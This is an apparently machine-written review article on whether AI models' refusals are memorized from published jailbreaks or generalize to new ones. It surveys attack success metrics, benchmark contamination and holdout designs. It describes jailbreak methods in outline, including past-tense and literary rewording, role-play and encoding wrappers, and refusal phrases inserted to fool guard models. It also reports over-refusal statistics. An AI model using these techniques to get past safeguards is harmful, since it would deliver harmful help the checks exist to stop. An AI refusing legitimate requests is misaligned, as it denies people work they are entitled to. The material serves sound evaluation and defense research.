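# Memorized and Generalized Refusals: Testing AI Models on Newer and Reworded Attacks

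## What it means to memorize a refusal

Developers train large language models to decline, or refuse, some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or writing a fraudulent email. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users have shared texts that get around these refusals, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or encoding it. These texts are called attack strings, or more commonly jailbreaks, and those that work in the same way form an attack family. Many attack strings are published in papers, code repositories and forums, where developers can read them and train the next model to refuse them.

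That last step makes a refusal hard to interpret, because generalized and memorized refusals look the same on a published attack string. A refusal is generalized if the model has learned to recognize the harmful request inside the string, in which case it will also refuse when someone changes the wording or the method. It is memorized if the model has learned only some feature of the wording it was trained on, and an attack with new wording will then get through.

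### How developers train refusals

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is to collect harmful requests, attach a refusal to each, and train the model to reproduce the refusals. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a public training set, WildJailbreak, that pairs each of 82,728 attack prompts with the refusal given to a plainly worded version of the same request. The set also includes 78,710 harmless prompts that look like attacks. Training on these should somewhat discourage the model from refusing a prompt only because it looks like an attack.

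In preference training, a person or another model marks which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer preferred. Recipes vary more for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the overview in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on short templated refusals restores refusal behavior but can substantially weaken reasoning, so other recipes use longer written safety reasoning, taken from a stronger model or from the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI moved from refusal training in o3 to what it calls safe-completion training, which focuses on the safety of the output, in GPT-5 Thinking.

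Refusals tend to be formulaic, with an apology and then a statement of inability. In an experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models reproduced a fixed refusal almost perfectly after roughly 100 training steps, both on harmful prompts used in training and on harmful prompts left out of it. They learned a fixed text unrelated to refusing just as quickly. The experiment doesn't show which features of a prompt trigger the refusal, and memorized and generalized refusals differ in those features.

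Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, did this with a pool of 180 attack prompts that an automated attack kept improving against the model while the model was learning. Write f(t | x) for the probability that the model gives to text t after prompt x. For an attack prompt x that aims at a compliant opening t, training lowers the sum of two penalties,

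−log(1 − f(t | x)) and −log f(r | x),

where r is a fixed refusal. The left-hand penalty is large when compliance is likely, the right-hand one when the refusal is unlikely. An ordinary training loss on harmless instructions goes alongside, to keep the model useful.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harm. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may lag months behind the newest attacks, whereas Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) retrained their classifier every week in *JailbreaksOverTime*. A product with both parts has no single training cutoff (the date after which no new data entered training), which matters when testing it on attacks that are new to it.

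### How evaluators score refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. In the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, slightly simplified, it is

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K ].

Here n is the number of requests, qᵢ is the i-th request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer to qᵢ on attempt t, K is the number of attempts allowed, and J is the person, rule or model that judges whether an answer counts as harmful help. The bracket is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

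The measured success rate depends heavily on K, the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Papers also count success differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists papers that average over attempts, papers that count a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt works, and papers that do so if any of several variants of the attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires a success to recur over repeated runs, which can cut the rate sharply. Even with K fixed, a success rate describes one configuration of an attack family that may have many, as *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out.

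The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for translation attacks on three models using a keyword rule, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate for the same attacks was 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were the request translated back into English. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 cases. The keyword rule agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the best model agreed 90.7% of the time. Model judges make more errors on harder material. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's benchmark, a panel of models passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and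 flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe.

Judges also use different criteria. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result is wrong, to separate a model's willingness from its ability. Maple and colleagues ask whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable or gives real help with it. Mazeika and colleagues' criterion seems better suited to studying memorization, since a weak model that tries and fails has still not refused.

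A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a count of over-refusals, the refusals of harmless requests. Evaluators count them with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common set, has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts (*Tulu 3*, 2024). *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models with higher safety scores tend to over-refuse more, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, score 98–99% on safety but answer only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. Guard models can over-refuse even more, and two of those tested in *Membrane* (2026) refused about three quarters of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set. Over-refusals are also worth examining because a model that refuses harmless prompts for their vocabulary probably refuses some harmful ones for the same poor reason.

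### How published attacks reach training data

Public test material consists of lists of harmful requests and collections of attack strings to wrap around them, and the two are easy to confuse.

AdvBench, from 2023, is the oldest of the widely used request lists. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) counts 520 harmful instructions and 574 harmful statements in it, on subjects such as violence, misinformation and cybercrime. The list is repetitive, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports several dozen entries on bombs alone. HarmBench has 510 requests: 200 like those in AdvBench, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background document and 110 that come with an image. Its makers reserve 410 for testing and forbid tuning on these or on anything with the same meaning. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.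 Only 55 are original, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so a model trained on the older lists has already been trained on part of JailbreakBench.

Attack strings come largely from users. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 of them, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Evaluators then combine such strings with harmful requests. One test in the suite for Tulu 3, an openly documented model, puts HarmBench requests into community templates, and both the requests and the templates were public before anyone ran the test.

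Some benchmark material gets into training data by accident, because models learn from text collected across the web and open benchmarks are on the web. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this risk as rising. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that the JailbreakBench repository holds 1,803 model responses to attacks as plain text with no access controls. The amount of overlap varies a great deal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared one body of safety training data with three public tests and found 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests in it, 3 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word. Such counts detect copied prompts but not shared topics. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training sets shares topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompt.

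Much of the rest is deliberate and open. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench requests and tested on other sets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used 504 requests from AdvBench, 372 from HarmBench and 97 from JailbreakBench, plus community attack prompts, as source data for small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *SafeInt* (2025) drew its training and test attacks from separate samples of AdvBench. These are all legitimate uses, and Chao and colleagues offer their collection of attack strings as a starting set for adversarial training.

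Commercial developers have a stronger reason to do the same. When Chao and colleagues ran the most popular template from one community site, it succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna, an open model, and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. Another attack in the same comparison still succeeded on 93% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 78% with GPT-4.

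Developers are right to patch the template even if doing so makes a benchmark less reliable, because anyone could copy it. Piet and colleagues compare attack detectors with antivirus software, which must stop known threats and ideally stops new ones too. But it is a mistake to read the zero as resistance to role-play attacks in general. To prevent this mistake, Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private, because developers can train against public ones. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates 26 benchmarks and finds that most score poorly on longevity and that more confidentiality would help.

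### Degrees of memorization

Memorization is a matter of degree. Piet and colleagues usefully split an attack prompt into the exploit, the text that gets around the refusal, and the payload, the harmful request.

The narrowest memorized refusal covers one exact string, and the model stops refusing if the string is edited at all. A slightly broader one covers a template, so the model refuses the same exploit whatever payload is inserted. Published attacks circulate mostly as templates, so refusing the whole template is about the least a competent patch should achieve.

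A refusal may instead depend on a surface cue, a word, phrase or format that often appears in harmful requests in the training data but isn't what makes them harmful. Such a refusal can survive extensive rewording as long as the cue remains. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), substituting words in harmful prompts removed about 16% of refusals in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 20% in the next size up and 8% in the largest tested, which has 27 billion parameters. On a second set of prompts, from XSTest, the effect was no smaller in the largest model, at 24%. Most refusals in these models therefore did not depend on the substituted words. The lost refusals seldom turned into harmful answers, so the absence of a refusal should not be counted as harm. In the largest model, the share of answers that a guard model classified as harmful rose by less than half a percentage point. Guard models also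 rely on surface cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that some of them treat refusal-like wording in an answer as a sign that the answer is harmless, and traces this shortcut to unbalanced training data.

At a broader level, a model may have learned a whole attack family. For example, it may have learned what role-play attacks have in common, so it refuses new ones but may still comply with encoded attacks. Whether to call this memorization is partly a matter of taste, since the refusal generalizes within the family but not outside it. In the most general case, the refusal depends only on the underlying request, whatever exploit is used.

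Refusals can also generalize across payloads to different degrees. A model could learn to refuse the 520 instructions in AdvBench under any disguise and still answer a harmful request that isn't on any list. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) checked for this by training on 100 HarmBench requests and testing on both those and 100 others. Tests need to vary both the exploit and the payload, because varying only one can't show whether the model has memorized the other.

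### Three kinds of holdout

Evaluators try to find out how broadly a refusal generalizes by testing the model on material it cannot have trained on, called a holdout.

A temporal holdout consists of items first published after the training data cutoff. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of attacks and ran it unchanged on attacks from the following months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. An outsider can use this design if they know the publication dates and the cutoff. However, a recently published attack may not be new, because users copy and adapt what already works. A string posted last week may be a light edit of one from two years ago.

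A paraphrase holdout directly tests whether a model's refusals depend on wording, using known items reworded to keep the same request. The rewording may soften the request, in which case a model that answers has done nothing wrong. It may also break the attack, in which case a refusal is not evidence that the defense works on new wording. The evaluator can check whether the attack still works by running the reworded item on a model without the defense.

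A family holdout excludes whole attack families from training and uses them only in the test. This is the most demanding test of a defense, but it requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders seldom know for commercial models. The result also depends on how the families are defined. Maple and colleagues sort single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and leaving out one of the seventeen mechanisms is a much easier test than leaving out one of the four families.

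With any of the three, the quantity of interest is the generalization gap:

gap = ASR on the holdout − ASR on the published set.

A gap near zero means that the defense does about as well on new material as on old. Memorization would produce a large positive gap, but other things can too. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured a version of this gap for ten guard models by comparing their accuracy on public prompts with their accuracy on newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. This result is consistent with memorization but does not establish it, because about half of the new prompts presented their requests as business or research matters, which may be harder to spot.

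The judge's errors also affect the measured gap. If the judge flags a share a of harmless answers and misses a share b of harmful ones, a true success rate p is measured as (1 − b)p + a(1 − p), and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). With the error rates that Maple and colleagues report, the factor is about 0.46, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 9. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both sets, which is doubtful. If it flagged 37.9% of harmless answers everywhere, their benchmark would have measured at least 37.9% unsafe answers under attack, but it measured 18.65%. The error rates must therefore shift with the mix of answers, and a judge that errs more on unfamiliar formats could produce a measured gap where there is no true one.

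### Two toy defenses

A hypothetical model refuses harmful requests that are asked plainly but complies with 60 out of 100 when they are wrapped in role-play. Its developer can add one of two defenses. With a string list, the model refuses any prompt that contains one of ten published role-play strings. With a request rule, the model refuses any prompt that asks for something harmful, regardless of the wrapping, and makes an error on 2 requests in 100.

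On the ten published strings, the list scores 0% and the rule 2%. An evaluator who saw only these scores would call them equal or slightly prefer the list. On ten new role-play strings, the list scores 60%, the same as having no list, and the rule still scores 2%, so the generalization gaps are 60 points and zero. Rewording the old strings gives the same result. The list also gives no protection against encoded requests, which are a different family. The rule may fail on these too if it can't decode them, but that failure would have nothing to do with memory. Putting a harmless question inside a published string also distinguishes the two, because the list refuses it and the rule lets it through.

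The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have worked much like the string list. Shen and colleagues ran the main community attack strings on three versions of the model from that year. The average success rate was 0.685 in the March version, 0.671 in June and 0.103 in November. The rate at which the model answered the forbidden questions when asked plainly stayed at about 0.41, so by November adding an attack string made an answer less likely. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when it came inside an old attack string. Light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective string from 0.477 to as much as 0.857.

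There is weaker evidence of a similar pattern in newer models. Maple and colleagues report a Resilience Gap, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. It measures the effect of an attack and differs from the generalization gap. For three of their eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6), the gap was negative, meaning that the attacks reduced the share of unsafe answers. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, the judge may have misread the answers, or the models may have refused anything that looked like an attack, whatever it contained. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would help to test the last possibility, but all 264 requests in the benchmark are harmful.

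## The view that models refuse familiar wording

Some researchers suspect that most refusals depend more on familiar wording than on what is being requested. In their view, refusal training mostly teaches models to recognize surface cues, so a low attack success rate on published prompts, which resemble the training data, is weak evidence that a model will refuse new ones.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues take this view in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026). They argue that standard safety tests mostly contain very explicit requests, close to the examples used in refusal training. A test can therefore be too familiar even if none of its prompts appears in the training data. They write that a model should refuse "because it understands what the user is trying to obtain", and they doubt that current models do.

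If this view is right, models should answer harmful requests with unfamiliar wording and refuse harmless requests that sound like harmful ones.

### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran a very simple test of unfamiliar wording in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as a question about the past, up to 20 times and somewhat differently each time. They counted a success if any rewording obtained a harmful answer, using GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based heuristic to judge the answers.

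With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones. It rose from 1% to 65% with Llama-3 as the judge, and from 13% to 73% with the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 53% when judged by GPT-4, but only to 25% when judged by Llama-3. Llama-3 8B, which ran with a system prompt that encourages refusal, reached 27% when judged by GPT-4. R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained on attacks, went from 23% to 98%. The size of the effect varies a good deal between judges, but it appears in every model with each judge. All of these models are now at least two years old.

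Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried older attack strings, which a program had optimized against the open model Vicuna. With Llama-3 as the judge, these strings succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o, while the past-tense rewordings succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively. An evaluator who tested only the optimized strings would have concluded that GPT-4o was far safer, though it did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the rewordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion infer that developers patch known attacks and leave models open to new ones. That seems likely, though strings optimized against Vicuna may also simply not transfer to GPT-4o.

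The attack worked nearly every time on requests about malware and fraud, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The paper attributes the difference to telltale words, which are more common in requests on the latter subjects, remain after a change of tense, and are enough to trigger a refusal. If so, the result directly supports the view. But the attack also struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event, and there is a simpler explanation for that. A question about the past doesn't ask for a poem, so even a cooperative answer would miss the original request.

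If missing examples cause the gap, adding them should close it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations in different proportions so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The attack success rates below are based on GPT-4's judgments, with 20 attempts per request.

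| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, even on requests not in the training set, so the model had learned something broader than 50 memorized questions. At the 5% mix, where the attack first stopped working, over-refusal also rose, from 3% to 22% of harmless borderline requests. Llama-3 8B, for comparison, refused 19%. The authors expect more data to improve this trade-off. They chose the harmless requests by topic, not tense, so the table doesn't show how often the retrained model would refuse an honest question about history, which is the mistake it seems most likely to make.

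### What repetition adds

The rise from 1% to 88% compares a direct request with up to 20 rewordings, and extra attempts alone can produce a figure that high. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The 88% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether a rewording works nearly always or one time in ten. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also report a 57% success rate for a single attempt on GPT-4o. The fair comparison is therefore 1% against 57%, which is still a very large effect.

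The figure of 57% also shows that the attempts were not independent. If they had been, 20 of them would have succeeded on practically every request, since 0.43²⁰ is close to zero, and yet 12 requests in 100 held out. The likely reason is that some requests are harder than others. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected success rate over K attempts is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

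For example, suppose that 88 of 100 requests each succeed on 65% of attempts and the other 12 never do. One attempt per request then succeeds on about 57% of requests, and 20 attempts succeed on 88%, as in the study. Differences between requests make the success rate over K attempts lower than 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the average chance of success per attempt across requests, so this formula gives an upper limit.

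The effect of repeating a request depends on the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes a baseline of plain harmful requests, sent once and then repeatedly. With repetition, the requests' success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.0% on Vicuna, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the effect of an attack. On GPT-4o, it rose only from 4.6% to 7.0%. Repeating the direct request would therefore have done little to narrow the gap that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in GPT-4o.

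Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama-3.1 8B, an attack that uses another model to search for better prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes. After 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. Similarly, if an evaluator measuring a generalization gap gives the new attacks 20 attempts and the old ones a single attempt, some of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

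### Retests on newer models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that describe them, and their version of the past-tense attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests with GPT-4o, close to the reported 88%. When they ran all 30 attacks on ten models, attacks that only rephrase the request were the weakest class, with an average success rate of 39.3%, compared with 66.0% for attacks that put the request in a formal structure such as code.

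The newer models' results in their test varied widely by attack. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded on 29.5% of requests on average, but six never worked and one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 9.1%, with half the attacks at zero and one at 82%. This is roughly what one would expect if each model had learned to recognize only certain kinds of attack, but a good general defense with a few gaps would produce the same pattern. The numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. Formal structures averaged only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B in this test, whereas He and colleagues, using another judge and eight templates per request, measured at least 83.5% on both gpt-oss models for one published attack that uses code.

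*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), the most recent retest of past-tense rewording, covers three image generators, including GPT-Image-2 and a current Gemini model. The headline success rates range from 67% to 100% for a version of the attack that adapts to refusals. A breakdown in the same paper gives averages of 33.8% without the adaptation and 62.3% with it, which are hard to reconcile with the headline rates. It seems safe to conclude only that the rewording still works on some systems.

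Galisai and colleagues ran a much broader test of unfamiliar wording. They took requests from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, had a model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles, and sent both versions to 31 recent models. The direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%, ranging from 36.8% to 64.7% across the styles. Rewritten requests succeeded 16.7% of the time against Anthropic's models and more than 65% of the time against those of several other companies.

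The strongest evidence for this view is a gap of about 51 points. But the rewritten prompts differ from the originals in more than style, because each also gives the model an interpretive task. Galisai and colleagues acknowledge that their method exploits the conflict between doing the task well and staying safe, in addition to any unfamiliarity. A model could recognize the harmful request and still fail to refuse it because it put the task ahead of safety.

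Other recent tests show the same pattern in only some models. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resistance to two sets of direct, published attacks and to an automated attack that revises its prompt after each refusal. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 on the published sets and 38 on the automated attack. Gemini 3 scored 95, 96 and 20. But Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three, and Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 99. The automated attack also gets more attempts, so the low scores aren't due to new wording alone. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were again the weakest attack and an automated search the strongest, but the search succeeded on only 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. The view seems to describe a real weakness that some developers have greatly reduced.

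Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, looked for the weakness more directly. They assume that a chatbot's defenses consist of separate checks, each of which examines either the input or the output for either literal wording or intent, and they designed 13 techniques that each target one check. On GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, techniques aimed at literal checks on the input had a severity-weighted success rate of 13%, while those aimed at checks on the output reached 72–79%. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that current defenses are strongest on literal wording and weaker on intent. Their result can also count against the view, because the natural way to get past a literal check is to disguise the words. If disguised words mostly fail, the models must be recognizing something other than the usual spelling.

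### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The view also predicts refusals of harmless requests that share their vocabulary with harmful ones. Requests from people who defend computer systems can test this, because defenders have to talk about attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The three models, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of the requests that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Vague answers that avoided giving usable help counted as refusals.

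These are different requests, so the ratio may partly reflect what the students were asking for. Someone analyzing malware uses more security terms than someone reading a log file, and is also asking about something more dangerous. In the same study, the researchers made a better-controlled comparison using requests in which students claimed permission by saying that they were defenders or were taking part in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, and 13.7% when the researchers removed the claims but left the tasks unchanged. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attacks, since attackers often make them.

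*Memorized and Generalized Refusals* also tests whether keywords alone could explain the refusals, and the results complicate the view that models refuse familiar wording. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a refused request above an answered one. Guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only whether a request contained security terms or a claim of permission scored 0.572, while one given an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its overall content, scored 0.827. The models were evidently doing more than matching words. They seem to have refused requests whose overall content was close to harmful content, although an embedding also reflects wording and can't cleanly separate the two.

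An experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also supports this view. The paper defines a refusal trigger as a harmless part of a harmful training request that the model comes to associate with refusing, such as a polite opening or the mention of an ordinary activity. To isolate these triggers, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then gave refusal training, mixed with ordinary harmless instructions, to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders before this training and 71.4% afterwards.

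They then made the remainders progressively less like the originals. Paraphrases that kept every detail hardly changed the refusal rate, which was 70.6%, but rewrites that dropped several details lowered it to 45.4%. This counts against the view that the model was refusing familiar wording, and suggests that it had tied its refusals too broadly to topics and situations.

To fix this, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the harmless remainders. When 248 of these replaced about 22,000 general instructions in training, refusals on Koala, a set of everyday requests, fell from 57.2% to 21.1%. The model also became less safe, with the success rate for plain harmful requests in one benchmark rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model trained on general instructions had also refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics problems, which no commercial model does. The mechanism may well be real, but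 the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to commercial models.

The cruder forms of this mistake seem to have become rarer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts are close to saturated on the six models it tested. But those sets are public, so developers can train on them as easily as on attack strings. A model that answers every prompt in XSTest may only have learned that prompts like those are fine.

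*When Refusal Looks Safe* describes the clearest case of reliance on a surface cue, in which guard models treat refusal-like wording as a sign that an answer is harmless. WildGuardMix, one of the unbalanced training sets, has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". The researchers inserted short statements of refusal into otherwise unchanged harmful answers. At least one of three such statements changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on this dataset, to harmless for 37.7% of the answers. Three neutral sentences, inserted in the same way, did so for 0.7%.

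Two other guards were trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose makers had added 5,200 safe answers of more varied kinds. Refusal statements changed these guards' verdicts for 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, close to the rates for neutral sentences. Developers can also weaken the shortcut without retraining. The researchers suppressed a small number of internal components in seven guards, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%.

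### Whether rewording changes the request

The main reply to this view is that sensitivity to wording doesn't prove memorization, because new wording can change what a person is plausibly asking for. A question about how people did something in the past could come from someone studying history, but a direct demand for instructions is hard to read that way. A model that fully understood both prompts might still answer the question and refuse the demand.

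Some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own results support the reply. They also tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, and the past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview. When the attack succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often treated it as a historical question and answered. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain this poor decision, since the model had already identified the danger. The answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, which made many of them less useful to an attacker.

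The future-tense results fit this reply quite well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but rather badly for GPT-4o. If past-tense requests succeed because models read them as questions about history, future-tense requests should succeed much less often. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5% of future-tense requests succeeded, compared with 53% of past-tense ones. On GPT-4o, 61% of future-tense requests still succeeded, which the historical reading can't explain, though the model may have treated them as speculation.

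The distinction matters for predicting the next failure, even though a harmful answer is just as harmful under either explanation. A model with too generous a policy on historical questions should fail on other requests that sound historical but refuse other harmful requests, while a model that relies on familiar wording could fail on almost any unfamiliar phrasing. The past-tense study can't establish which kind of model GPT-4o was. A generous policy on historical questions can't explain the guard-model result, though, because the harmful text in that experiment stayed the same word for word.

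## The view that refusals generalize beyond their training examples

Other researchers, including teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, report that refusals can carry over to attacks missing from the training data. Most make the fairly modest claim that a defense trained on some attacks of one kind will stop most others of that kind, and that it will stop more of them when the training data is more varied and the model is more capable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own retraining experiment fits this claim, since the refusals carried over to past-tense requests left out of training.

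If this view is right, the generalization gap should be small within an attack family, and it should shrink as the training examples become more varied.

### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a developer gets from observing a single successful attack. Developers had released several defenses meant to stop every attack, but others publicly broke them within hours. The team therefore proposed watching for new attacks and quickly blocking each kind.

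The researchers collected training examples by running six attack families on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They built one test set by running the same attacks on 100 different requests, and a second by running altered versions of the attacks on another 100. In the hardest condition, the defender saw only one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, spread over different harmful requests.

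The strongest defense used these imitations to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a model that screens prompts. The training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team then reset the guard's threshold so that it refused harmless training prompts at the same rate as before. With the guard in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones.

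These are relative reductions, which make the two results look closer than they are. After training, the attacks succeeded at 0.4% of their original rate on the first test set and 6.4% on the second, or 16 times as much. But the gap in percentage points is small. Peng and colleagues report an average success rate of about 1.3% over both sets after training. If both sets started at the same rate, that rate was roughly 38%, and training cut it to about 0.2% on the same attacks and 2.4% on the altered ones, a gap of a little over 2 points.

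### The pattern filter and the trained guard

The same study tested a defense much like the string list described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a search pattern for each example and each imitation. It had up to five tries to find a pattern that matched the attack but no known harmless prompt. The filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one pattern. With one example per family, it cut the success rate on the same attacks more than 15-fold, so an evaluator with only that test set would have called it a strong defense. On the altered attacks, however, it lost much more of its effect than the guard did.

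Both defenses had the same examples to learn from, so comparing them shows fairly directly how memorizing differs from generalizing. The comparison is imperfect because Llama Guard 2 could already recognize many harmful prompts before the experiment, and that earlier training may explain some of its success on the altered attacks. Results from two other defenses in the study suggest that it does. A small classifier that used only embeddings of the prompts also did much worse on the altered attacks, while Llama Guard 2 did better than the classifier even without fine-tuning, when the team just put five similar attacks into its instructions.

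With 1,000 imitations per family in the training set, attackers succeeded against the guard about 1.3% of the time on average. Without imitations, they succeeded 12% of the time, even though the team repeated the original examples to keep the training set the same size. The imitations helped the pattern filter less, roughly halving attackers' success rate.

A classifier that relies on a single cue misses every training attack that lacks it. If the training set is one attack string repeated many times, every word in the string appears in every attack, so relying on an odd turn of phrase works as well in training as relying on the harmful request. With a thousand different wordings, most words appear in a smaller share of the attacks, and the classifier has to find something that more of them have in common. The pattern filter doesn't, because it can add another pattern for each new wording.

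But varied examples make a cue unreliable only if the cue itself varies among them. If all thousand imitations use the same trick, the classifier can learn to recognize the trick and ignore the request.

### How new the altered attacks were

The main objection to the 93.6% figure is that the altered attacks were close relatives of those in training.

| Attack family | Change in the altered version |
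|---|---|
| Prompts that another model refines step by step | Disguised spelling |
| Requests nested in a writing or coding task | A different task |
| Instructions to relax the rules | One more instruction |
| Long prompts full of examples | More examples |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | Encoded messages |
| Encoded requests | A different code |

A long prompt with more examples is hardly a new attack. Encoding the messages of a gradual escalation is a bigger change, but encoding was one of the six attack families in training. The harmful requests were also less varied than the separate samples suggest, because they all came from AdvBench's repetitive list.

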